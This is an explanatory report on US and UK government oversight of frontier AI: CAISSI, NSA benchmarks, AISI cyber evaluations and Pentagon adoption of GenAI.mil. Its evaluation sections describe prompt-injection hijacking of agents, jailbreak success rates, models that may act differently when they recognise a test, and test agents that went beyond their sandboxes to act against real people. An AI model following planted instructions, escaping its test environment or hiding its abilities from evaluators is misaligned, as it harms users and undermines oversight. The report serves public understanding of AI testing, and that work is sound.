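The same memorandum tells the security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The NSA therefore evaluates these models, protects them and will probably use them. Its interest in getting good models quickly could make it less cautious when it evaluates them, though it would also be harmed by a model that leaked the agency's secrets.

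The executive order's benchmark covers only cyber capability, so biological and chemical risks stay with CAISSI and its partners in TRAINS. CAISSI also keeps the assessments of Chinese models, the unclassified cyber tests and the voluntary standards. On the benchmark itself, however, the three lead agencies need only consult NIST's director, among others. According to Wall Street Journal sources cited by Gizmodo, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISSI was already doing.

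### Did CAISSI stop publishing?

On 9 June, a week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISSI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order. CAISSI was to continue testing internally. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources but identified one of the officials as Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to Gizmodo's summary, the instruction came amid worry that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people mount cyberattacks or build biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman replied, without denying the report, that numerous agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

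The centre still published assessments of two Chinese models after the reported instruction. It released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July, five weeks after the instruction, and the same month it published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) jointly with the British institute. Later accounts often describe this pause as a complete halt. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November, says that the centre "has stopped publishing its research".

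Since taking its new name, CAISSI has also issued practices for handling incidents during training and testing. On 24 November it released a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model adds to what a person could do without it (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). The public can comment on the draft until 22 February 2027.

Reports on American models seem to have stopped appearing. NIST's list of AI news in early December includes assessments of Chinese models but none of American models, though the list is incomplete and omits the assessment of GLM-5.2. Some findings on Chinese models may also have been dropped. Khanna complains that CAISSI no longer reports whether these models spread propaganda or censor their answers, even though the administration's own AI Action Plan asked for such evaluations. The key findings on GLM-5.2 are consistent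 with his complaint, since they cover ability, safeguards and security but not political content.

Budd asked the White House to let CAISSI publish again "to the extent possible". He argued, largely on commercial grounds, that CAISSI's published work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models helps American businesses avoid unsafe products, and that open findings help other researchers build better tests. He didn't object to the NSA's new role and wanted the two bodies to work together.

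Another concern is that the centre reports informally to a White House office. According to the Associated Press, critics fear that political staff could soften or bury a finding that embarrassed an AI company. Others think closeness to the president might bring the centre more money and attention, both of which it needs.

### A framework that stayed secret

On 3 August, around the end of the 60 days, the White House said it had finished the voluntary testing framework. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House didn't release the document, name the measures or say when companies would start using it. CBS News (2026) found on 10 September that the text was still not public.

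By then Protect Democracy, a US non-profit group, had sued federal agencies to get the US AI evaluation framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The group had asked for the records under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government documents but allows agencies to withhold some material. The first batch of 132 pages arrived quickly, with nearly all of the pages blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from it beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions, one of them Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. The group plans to continue the case.

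### Who gets the newest models

The White House intervened more directly while officials were still writing the framework. In June the administration, citing security, forced Anthropic to disable a powerful new model. Sy and Hudgins, in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*, call the move unprecedented. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* gives a slightly different sequence, in which the government limited Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to citizens and Anthropic then suspended Fable 5. Both accounts say the government's action led to the shutdown, but they differ on how directly the government ordered it.

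Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic had been choosing which organisations could use Mythos to look for flaws in their own software. OpenAI had a similar programme named Daybreak. In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that both companies' lists of early users now needed government approval through a programme named Gold Eagle. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the White House described participation as voluntary and that CNBC's sources disagreed. Two months later, the White House asked companies to hold back new models from Britain's testers.

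Both descriptions could be partly right. The order provides for companies and the government to choose trusted partners together, and it doesn't require anyone to join. But a company that had just seen the government get a rival's model switched off would hesitate to refuse. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress look at how the Anthropic case affects companies' willingness to comply. Anthropic was also in a contract dispute with the Pentagon, which made a refusal riskier.

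The administration has a fair argument for taking part in these choices. It may know things an AI company doesn't, such as which water utility a foreign intelligence service has already broken into, or whether a proposed partner has links to such a service. It can also weigh the needs of a small hospital that no AI company would think of as a customer. But a government that chooses in private can reward friends and punish critics, and a firm that gets a strong hacking model months before its competitors gains a real advantage.

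### Secrecy and outside checks

Publishing a benchmark would create security risks. The test tasks might reveal which kinds of attack the NSA fears most, or which weaknesses it knows about. A developer who knew the threshold could train a model to score just below it, and a list of covered models would help thieves choose which weights to steal. Test secrecy also makes scores more reliable, according to Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which built a chemistry test with CAISSI. He says in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that models learn widely circulated tests, so a high score may show only that a model has seen the questions before. He thinks governments need tests that no model has seen.

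These are good reasons to hide the questions, the answers and probably the exact threshold, but they apply much less to the rules around the test. An attacker gains little from knowing how a company can challenge a result, what the NSA may do with a model during the 30 days, or what a hospital must show to become a trusted partner. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, argues that keeping such terms among a few powerful people invites corruption, as well as mistakes that openness would catch. The government could address much of her complaint by publishing the procedure and keeping the tasks classified.

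The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. It wants the Pentagon to appoint outside assessors for the benchmark from the federally funded research and development centres. These are non-profit laboratories that work for the government under long-term contracts, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, but the federation thinks this is manageable because the contracts already exist.

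These assessors have no stake in an AI company's success, but their independence from the NSA would be weak, because the Pentagon would choose them and the NSA is part of the Pentagon. A laboratory that depends on defence contracts might hesitate to tell the NSA that its benchmark is poor. Using these assessors would still be more of a check than exists now, since one with the right clearance could at least spot a technical error.

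The Federation of American Scientists had made a broader proposal two weeks earlier. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that safety claims rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or buy from evaluators they choose, and it calls for an independent body to accredit and fund evaluators instead. The complaint overlooks CAISSI's 40-odd evaluations, but it is close to true for hospitals or foreign governments deciding whether to trust an American model, because they can't read most of those evaluations.

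## How do government testers examine a model, and what have they found?

AISI and CAISSI publish enough about their methods for an outsider to follow a test from start to finish. The two bodies work in much the same way, and both use AISI's Inspect software. CAISSI did most of its published testing under its former name, CAISI.

### Choosing a threat and building the tasks

A tester first has to decide which harm to look for. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists what a test of dangerous abilities should specify, including the harmful outcome, who is attempting it and what they already have, the obstacle the model removes, and how much faster, larger or better hidden the attack becomes as a result. By this standard, asking a model to explain how nerve agents work is a poor test, because a textbook can do that too. A better test would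 check whether someone with a chemistry degree and a search engine gets further with the model's help.

The easiest tests to run are questions with known answers. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) points out that most earlier biology benchmarks relied on single questions, which test a model's knowledge but don't show whether it could guide someone through weeks of work.

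The simpler hacking tests are "capture the flag" puzzles, small programs with a deliberate flaw that lets a successful attacker read a hidden piece of text. CAISI has a set of 285 difficult ones. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, is closer to real hacking. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. More powerful attacks score higher, from causing a crash up to running any code the attacker chooses on the target.

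Neither kind of task involves finding a way through a whole network. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that puzzles are too simple and unrealistic to judge advanced systems, and that they hardly represent defenders watching for intruders. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are practice networks with several operating systems, a realistic layout and defensive tools.

### Getting the model's best performance

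A model's score depends heavily on how testers run it. For agent tests, CAISI connects the model to tools through a standard controlling program and sets a budget. The budget was 300 messages on ExploitBench and a million tokens per task on the puzzles, with text the model reads counted at a reduced rate. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model scored 5–10% lower on mathematics without a custom prompt from its Chinese developer. To check that it had set up GLM-5.2 properly, CAISI reproduced some of the developer's published scores.

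Safeguards make a model's ability harder to measure, because a model that refuses to attack a practice network gets a zero, the same score as a model that is unable to attack it. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards, which help testers tell these cases apart.

Models have two layers of safeguards. System-level safeguards are separate programs that check what goes into and comes out of the model, and the company can switch them off for a tester. Model-level safeguards are refusals the company has trained into the weights. When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with American models in July 2026, it used versions of the American models without system-level safeguards but left the trained refusals in every model. So these tests may slightly understate what someone could get from a model after retraining it.

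### Comparing the score with people

The Last Ones, an older AISI range, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network across about 20 machines. NIST estimates that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, which provides a comparison needed to interpret a model's score. A model that finishes the range has done a few days' skilled work.

For biology and chemistry, it is often more useful to compare beginners with and without a model. Scale Labs ran such a study with the biosecurity group SecureBio and researchers from Oxford and Berkeley. Beginners with AI help consistently did better than those with only an internet search, and on several benchmarks they beat trained experts. This wasn't a government test. All the tasks were done on a computer, so the study couldn't measure the practical laboratory skill that growing a pathogen also takes.

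### Testing the safeguards

For this step the testers switch the safeguards back on. CAISI sent 30 openly malicious hacking requests to GLM-5.2, first plainly and then with a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get a model to ignore its rules. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks and used the one that worked best. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests either way, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

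CAISI then gave GLM-5.2 ten ExploitBench tasks that involve building real attacks, without stating a malicious purpose, and it never refused. An attacker who doesn't reveal his intentions would therefore not be refused either. This is hard to fix, because security professionals build the same attacks to test their own employers' systems.

### What a few attempts can prove

Long tests are expensive, so testers often run them only about ten times, and results from so few attempts are easy to misread. Suppose a model tries ten times to break into a network and fails every time. If its true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of ten failures is (1 − p)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 26%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 26%.

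A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35) and a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success. To show that its success rate is below 1%, a tester would need about 300 failures in a row.

In July 2026, British and American testers jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the most capable closed models they had tried managed six and seven. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, and one success is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 39%. With slightly worse luck, the testers would have reported that Kimi K3 couldn't complete it at all. They also reported the model's average progress, step 17 of 32, which makes better use of ten attempts than counting successes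 alone.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If all ten fail because the tester gave the model a broken tool, they count as one piece of evidence.

### Turning many tests into one number

CAISI combines its benchmarks using item response theory, a method from school examinations. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)). CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then scales the abilities so that each 400-point increase multiplies a model's odds of success by ten.

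In its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gave the model 800 points, compared with 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A 460-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time. The gap varied widely by subject. The two models were nearly level in mathematics, but on the hacking puzzles DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

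The same evaluation shows why testers keep some tasks private. DeepSeek's model looked about as good as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, but it performed more like a model released eight months earlier on CAISI's benchmarks, which include unpublished ones. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

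### Zero Energy

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI responded by building harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest is Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted way in.

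AISI built the cyber range with the American security firm SpecterOps. The network has three separate parts, for office work, management and research, each with its own directory of users and computers. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic and automated protection on individual machines. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the task, drawing on AISI's technical report. The model starts on a computer connected to the network, with hacking tools but no login for the company's systems. It has to take control of the research section by obtaining the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. AISI gave the models no guidance beyond this objective.

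| Model | Result | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the cyber range. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% on this network.

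The models' methods impressed AISI as much as their score. The models formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI hadn't seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It said the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability.

AISI's report also gives many reasons for caution. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so a member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra wouldn't get the same help. Nobody was watching the network for intruders or responding to alarms. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that protects login secrets because the feature didn't work well with the simulation, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings let the model disguise its connections as internal ones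 and reach protected services without breaking into the outer machines first, which AISI had intended to be necessary.

These points make Zero Energy easier than a well-run company network, but other differences may make it harder. The range has no real employees to trick and none of the forgotten old systems that attackers often exploit. Real networks also contain configuration mistakes, and the models had to find this one for themselves. The result is strong evidence that the two models can get through a fairly well-defended small network when nobody is watching, but much weaker evidence that they could get through one with an alert security team, which would have many hours in which to notice them. The range's network is entirely on the company's own premises, which AISI calls unusual today, since most organisations rely on cloud services.

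### DeepSeek and planted instructions

An AI agent that reads emails or web pages may come across instructions written by an attacker. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise the morning's messages, one of which contains an instruction to send the user's passwords to a stranger. If the agent obeys, the attacker has hijacked it. CAISI also calls this indirect prompt injection. Any government office that lets agents read outside material faces this risk.

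CAISI tests for agent hijacking with scenarios that pair a legitimate task with a malicious one hidden in the data. The agent works in a simulated environment with tools, and the tester counts how often the agent completes the malicious task. CAISI started from AgentDojo, a public set of scenarios, and added its own scenarios and attacks.

In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, followed planted instructions about 12 times as often as agents running on the American frontier models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, downloaded and ran malware, and handed over login details. With a common jailbreak,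 R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The hijacking figure matters more to an organisation choosing a model, because the organisation would be the victim. The jailbreak figure matters more to everyone else, though less than it seems, since a criminal can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model anyway. A ratio of 12 is hard to interpret because NIST's announcement leaves out the underlying rates. It could mean 60% against 5%, or 6% against 0.5%, which would call for quite different precautions.

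Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, used the report to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI has to promote American AI, but some of its later findings favour Chinese models. In July 2026 none of 31 public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. When an automated system searched for attacks tailored to it, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than closed American ones. CAISI had found in 2025 that an American model could match DeepSeek's best for 35% less, but in May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. The 2025 comparison applies to the DeepSeek models it tested and shouldn't be used to judge every Chinese model.

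### A chemistry benchmark

DualChem, which Scale AI published on 28 October 2026, covers chemistry that has both legitimate and harmful uses. The government chose the subject, and its experts helped decide the range of questions. Sehwag (2026) explains in *Introducing DualChem* that the questions are deliberately ambiguous, because the same answer could help an honest researcher or a poisoner.

The benchmark has 600 questions on topics such as designing and making molecules. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which typically answered about half the questions correctly. The best answered about 67% correctly, according to FedScoop.

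Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, was most surprised by how little a model's own judgement of risk affected its behaviour. Models often recognised that a question could have a harmful use but answered it anyway. She had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Training a model to recognise danger may therefore not be enough to make it act on that judgement.

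Whether an accuracy of 50% is reassuring or worrying depends partly on who is using the model. A beginner following a procedure with several steps would probably make a mistake somewhere and might be hurt. A trained chemist could spot many of the errors and use the rest of the answer. DualChem doesn't show how much the models help either of them, because it scores the models' answers and not what people manage to do with them. CAISI's private biology benchmark records whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is correct.

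### Too little effort, and models that recognise a test

Tests can easily underestimate a model. More than half of GPT-6 Astra's successes on Zero Energy took over 40 hours, so a tester who stopped every run at 40 hours would have recorded most of them as failures. AISI thinks that better tools around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could each improve on the results it recorded. A determined state could supply all three, and could spend far longer on one target than a small institute can spend on one model. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

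A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Language models learn from text that includes a great deal about AI testing, and an invented company with no real staff may reveal that the scenario is a test. The model might then behave more cautiously than it would in ordinary use, or perform worse than it could. This makes failures and refusals less reliable as evidence than successes. A model that breaks into Zero Energy has shown that it can do so, even if it recognised the exercise, but a refusal in a test may not predict a refusal later.

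Cheating can inflate a model's score, and NIST lists a post on the subject on CAISI's research blog. For example, an agent with internet access might look up a published solution to a puzzle, and its score would then be poor evidence of how it would handle a new problem.

### When tests reached real systems

In 2026, during cyber tests at several organisations, including AISI, models went beyond their practice environments and acted on real outside systems. AISI had given agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, agents used that access to take what AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) calls "sustained action against real people", which was not part of their task.

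AISI reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests. With help from the NCSC, it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered the design of the tests and their environments. By 1 October it was ready to resume most of its testing. The changes may make the tests less accurate, since an agent with restricted internet access has fewer resources than the attacker it simulates. Monitoring a test live also takes far more effort when a run lasts two days.

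On 16 October, American agencies led by CISA and the NSA issued guidance urging frontier developers to strengthen the isolated environments, or sandboxes, in which they test models, and recommending independent testing. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) calls it the government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on the subject, but it is voluntary. In November, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a practice network. Although AISI had already made its own security changes, a misconfigured router still let the model skip part of the intended route. That mistake gave access only to other parts of the practice network, but a similar one at the network's outer edge could have given access to the internet.

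## What do armed forces use AI for, and how fast is that use growing?

Judging by the number of users, armed forces mostly use AI for office work. The Pentagon's largest AI programme is a chat service for its staff. According to a person familiar with OpenAI's government work, most military work is unclassified and consists largely of routine documents in personnel, logistics and contracting (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*). The most disputed uses involve far fewer people. One way to sort all these uses is by how many human decisions come between the AI's output and the use of force.

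### From paperwork to weapons

Office work is the military use of AI furthest from combat. On 26 June, the CDAO began moving GAMECHANGER, a search tool covering more than 50,000 defence policy documents, into GenAI.mil so staff could look up rules through a language model (CDAO, 2026). If the model invents a rule, someone may waste time or break a regulation.

The US Air Force uses a system named PANDA, built on software from the American company C3 AI, to predict which aircraft parts will soon fail, so that mechanics can replace them before they do. PANDA looks for patterns in sensor readings and repair records. C3 AI said in May 2025 that the Air Force had raised the ceiling on its contract to $450 million. Logistics is a little closer to the fighting, because an enemy who can predict a supply route can attack it. General Randall Reed, who heads US Transportation Command, said in September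 2026 that AI would help make military supply movements less predictable.

Software alone already writes some of the intelligence analysis that commanders may act on within hours. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the part of the Pentagon that studies satellite images, sends out some reports produced this way. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, its director at the time, said in June 2025 that "no human hands" took part in producing them.

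Public examples of AI in cyber operations are mostly defensive. DARPA ran a two-year contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. By the time it ended in August 2025, the finalists' systems had found 18 flaws that nobody had planted for the contest. Language models have become much better at hacking since then, but armed forces say very little about using them to attack foreign networks.

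The Royal Navy, the UK Commando Force and the army's 16 Air Assault Brigade use Cobalt, a platform from the British company Arondite, for planning. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) describes Cobalt as a "mission orchestration platform", which presumably means it helps people and machines coordinate an operation.

According to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said specialists still draw up target lists "independent of AI". He said AI could work out the best time to strike a target they have chosen, taking into account the weather, the positions of American and allied forces, and the likely consequences. Timing affects who gets hurt, because the number of people near a target can change during the day. US forces reportedly made extensive use of AI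 tools in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 war against Iran, but Michael was describing what AI could do, so his remarks don't establish that it chose the timing of any particular strike.

Armed forces apply AI most directly to the use of force in targeting, where software such as Maven helps people find and choose what to strike, and in weapons that guide themselves.

Distance from combat is only a rough guide to how much harm an AI mistake can do. On 5 October 2026 Steve Feinberg, the US deputy defence secretary, ordered a pilot in which AI will help decide how secret a piece of information is. This is office work, but if a war plan were classified at too low a level, an enemy could get hold of it.

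DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that the pilot uses the Air Force's Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). A small-scale deployment is due to start within six months. If it works, ACME will become the single reference for the Pentagon's original classification decisions, which only specially designated officials have been allowed to make. The Pentagon didn't immediately answer questions about which models it would use.

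There is a good case for trying automated classification. The Air Force told potential suppliers in August that the present manual process has high error rates and frequently over-classifies documents, and that the Pentagon has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Josh Wallin, a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, agrees that over-classification keeps information from people who need it, including allies. But he warns that an automated system could make mistakes faster than people do, and that an adversary might work out a secret by combining many harmless-looking documents. The pilot would therefore have to compare ACME's errors with those of human officials, and count released secrets separately from over-classified documents, because releasing one secret can do more harm than over-classifying a thousand harmless documents.

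### The strategy of January 2026

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the Pentagon's current approach in a memorandum of 9 January 2026, published by the Department of War (2026). He ordered an "AI-first" force and named seven projects to set the pace:

| Area | Project | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Warfighting | Swarm Forge | Have elite units and technology firms try out new ways of fighting with and against AI |
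| Warfighting | Agent Network | Develop agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out an attack |
| Warfighting | Ender's Foundry | Speed up AI-based simulation |
| Intelligence | Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" |
| Intelligence | Project Grant | Make deterrence more dynamic and its results easier to interpret |
| Enterprise | GenAI.mil | Give about three million staff direct access to leading models |
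| Enterprise | Enterprise Agents | Work out how to build and deploy office agents quickly and securely |

Each project has one accountable leader, who reports progress every month, and its intended users had to give a first demonstration within six months. Every military department and combatant command had to pick at least three projects of its own to follow these. The purposes in the table are Hegseth's aims, and some are very ambitious. For example, engineers might update a jammer's software in hours, but nobody builds a new missile that quickly.

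The memorandum also changed how the Pentagon handles delay. An office that refuses CDAO's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal to Michael, and a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement not set by law. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may lose funding. New commercial models should reach military users within 30 days of public release.

Hegseth reasoned that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum applies this principle both to GAMECHANGER and to an agent that helps carry out attacks. It is quite plausible for GAMECHANGER, where a person can check the answer against the original rule, but much harder to accept for the agent.

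### The growth of GenAI.mil

The Pentagon launched GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini. Staff saw a pop-up on their computers with the words "I want YOU to use AI". About a week later, people told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had not yet provided comprehensive guides or formal training.

GenAI.mil gained users very quickly at first. DefenseScoop reported 1.1 million after almost two months, by which time all but one of the services had made GenAI.mil their preferred AI platform. *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (DefenseScoop, 2026) reported 1.2 million in April, and *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported nearly 1.7 million by early July. The later figures in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) and *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*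 (Graham, 2026) are hard to reconcile. All of these numbers come from Pentagon officials.

| Date in 2026 | Users | Where the figure appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Early February | 1.1 million "unique users" so far | DefenseScoop |
| 23 April | More than 1.2 million "discrete users" | DefenseScoop |
| 12 June | 1.5 million, "every day" | DefenseScoop |
| 26 June | More than 1.6 million have used it | CDAO |
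| 2 July | Almost 1.7 million | Kelley |
| 22 September | 1.7 million have used it, about 500,000 of them nearly every day | Harper |
| 24 September | More than 2 million in one week | Graham |

Most of these figures are running totals of everyone who has ever tried the service, so they can never fall. Michael's claim in June that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" was almost certainly wrong, because the number fits that month's running total and his deputy, James Mazol, put near-daily users at half a million in September. That is about a sixth of the workforce, which is still a lot for a service less than ten months old.

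The September figures can't both be right if they count the same thing, because GenAI.mil can't have had more users in one week than in its whole history. Mazol may have repeated the July total. The weekly figure could also include people who used the models through another Pentagon system, or it could count visits rather than people.

Based on its running totals, GenAI.mil gained more than 500,000 users a month until early February and about 120,000 a month from then until July. This slowdown is unsurprising because the keenest people join first. Jacob Glassman, a senior official in Michael's directorate, doubts that everyone will end up using it, since many Pentagon staff are mechanics who don't spend the day at a computer.

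The number of users at the start is also uncertain. Michael said the Pentagon had 80,000 users of generative AI in December 2025, while Mazol gave about the same number for the start of Trump's second term, eleven months earlier. Those users had models built in-house by the Air Force Research Laboratory and others.

ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal on 31 August 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials meant ChatGPT for planning, policy, logistics and administration, and suggested Grok for jobs such as market research and managing supply chains. The Pentagon had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude but dropped it after a dispute over terms of use. The Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* had announced the partnership in February, more than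 six months before ChatGPT was added. That delay suggests the Pentagon was far from meeting Hegseth's 30-day target, although the target applies to new models from established suppliers.

### Users and useful work

A count of users doesn't show what they accomplished. Hegseth asked CDAO to measure both how much people use AI and how much it helps the mission, and said that future funding would largely depend on these measurements. The benefit is harder to measure than usage, and Glassman said there won't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for all of it. He compared the problem to measuring how much time Microsoft Word saved people who had used typewriters.

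If funding depends on usage figures and only the number of users is easy to count, managers have a reason to raise that number. Some already press their staff to use AI. Glassman described the workforce as "pressurized to use it". Another official said that staff may not bring in a piece of work unless they have run it through AI at least once (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The official sensibly wants them to learn a new skill, but the rule raises the number of users whether or not the work improves.

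Most of the evidence for the programme's benefits is anecdotes from people responsible for it. Michael said staff can load their papers into GenAI.mil and draft a report to Congress in five hours that would otherwise take 200. Glassman said a short-handed team used it for such a report and told him a week later that the report was their best in five years. CDAO says that users have cut many tasks "from months to days". These accounts may well be true, since language models are good at drafting from existing documents. But none of the officials said how long people spent checking the drafts, or how many errors got through.

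The count of agents is even harder to interpret. Glassman said in April that staff had built 100,000 of them within two weeks, and CDAO counted "hundreds of thousands" by late June. In September, an official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent, "I can't build agents." The official may have lacked a feature that others had, since CDAO was teaching sailors to build agents in July. The official and CDAO may also mean different things by "agent". Many of the 100,000 could be chatbots with saved instructions for one task, such as filling in a travel form, whereas the official wanted software that could act elsewhere on the network.

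The same official complained that GenAI.mil couldn't work inside an email inbox and had no API, the connection through which other programs send requests to a model. Users therefore have to copy material in and out of a chat window. At home, with a paid subscription to Claude, the official could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate, and the difference is probably due to slow government computers as well as missing features. Keeping agents out of inboxes does protect them from being hijacked by instructions planted in emails.

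According to Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee, the House's defence spending bill for 2027 would let Hegseth cut $1 billion across the department on the assumption that AI tools save money. They oppose the bill and call that assumption false, and they are right that nobody has published a measurement that would support such a figure.

### Why the Pentagon is hurrying

Hegseth's main reason is competition with other countries. He calls military AI a race and argues that the side that learns and updates its systems fastest will win. Graham reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, responded to calls for a slowdown in AI development by saying "unilateral disarmament" was the wrong approach. The argument is strongest for tools that improve through use, because a force that adopts them late also starts learning late. But it can't justify skipping a test that would show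 a system doesn't work, because fielding a broken system first gives no advantage over a rival.

Staff shortages are a more ordinary reason. The Pentagon lost what Glassman called "some really, really good people" through a scheme that paid employees to resign, and the war with Iran then gave the remaining staff more work. Managers may accept an imperfect draft from a model because they would otherwise have none, but fewer experienced people are left to notice the mistakes.

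Many employees also wanted the tools. Michael pointed out that they already used chatbots outside work but had no approved version at work. This demand probably explains much of the growth in the first two months. A secure service is also safer than having staff paste official documents into a public chatbot.

### What slows it down

Much military data sits in separate systems whose owners are reluctant to share it, so Hegseth gave them a deadline for explaining refusals. New software also needs an authorisation to operate, a formal security approval to run on a particular network. Getting one can take months, and parts of the Pentagon have often not accepted each other's approvals, which Hegseth wants them to do. He also lists testing, certification, contracting and hiring among the "blockers".

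Some of these obstacles only waste time, such as repeating the same security review for a second office. Others exist because somebody once connected an unsafe system to an important network. A board that meets monthly to remove barriers will hear from people whose projects are late, but nobody will tell it about the accidents a rule prevented.

Classified networks are a further problem. In September Mazol said the Pentagon would extend frontier models to its Secret network, its Top Secret network (JWICS) and its special access programmes, which are even more restricted. Some classified systems, including Maven, already had such models. Michael explained that secret work has to run on separate, air-gapped computers, so the Pentagon can't rely on commercial data centres for it, however many the industry builds.

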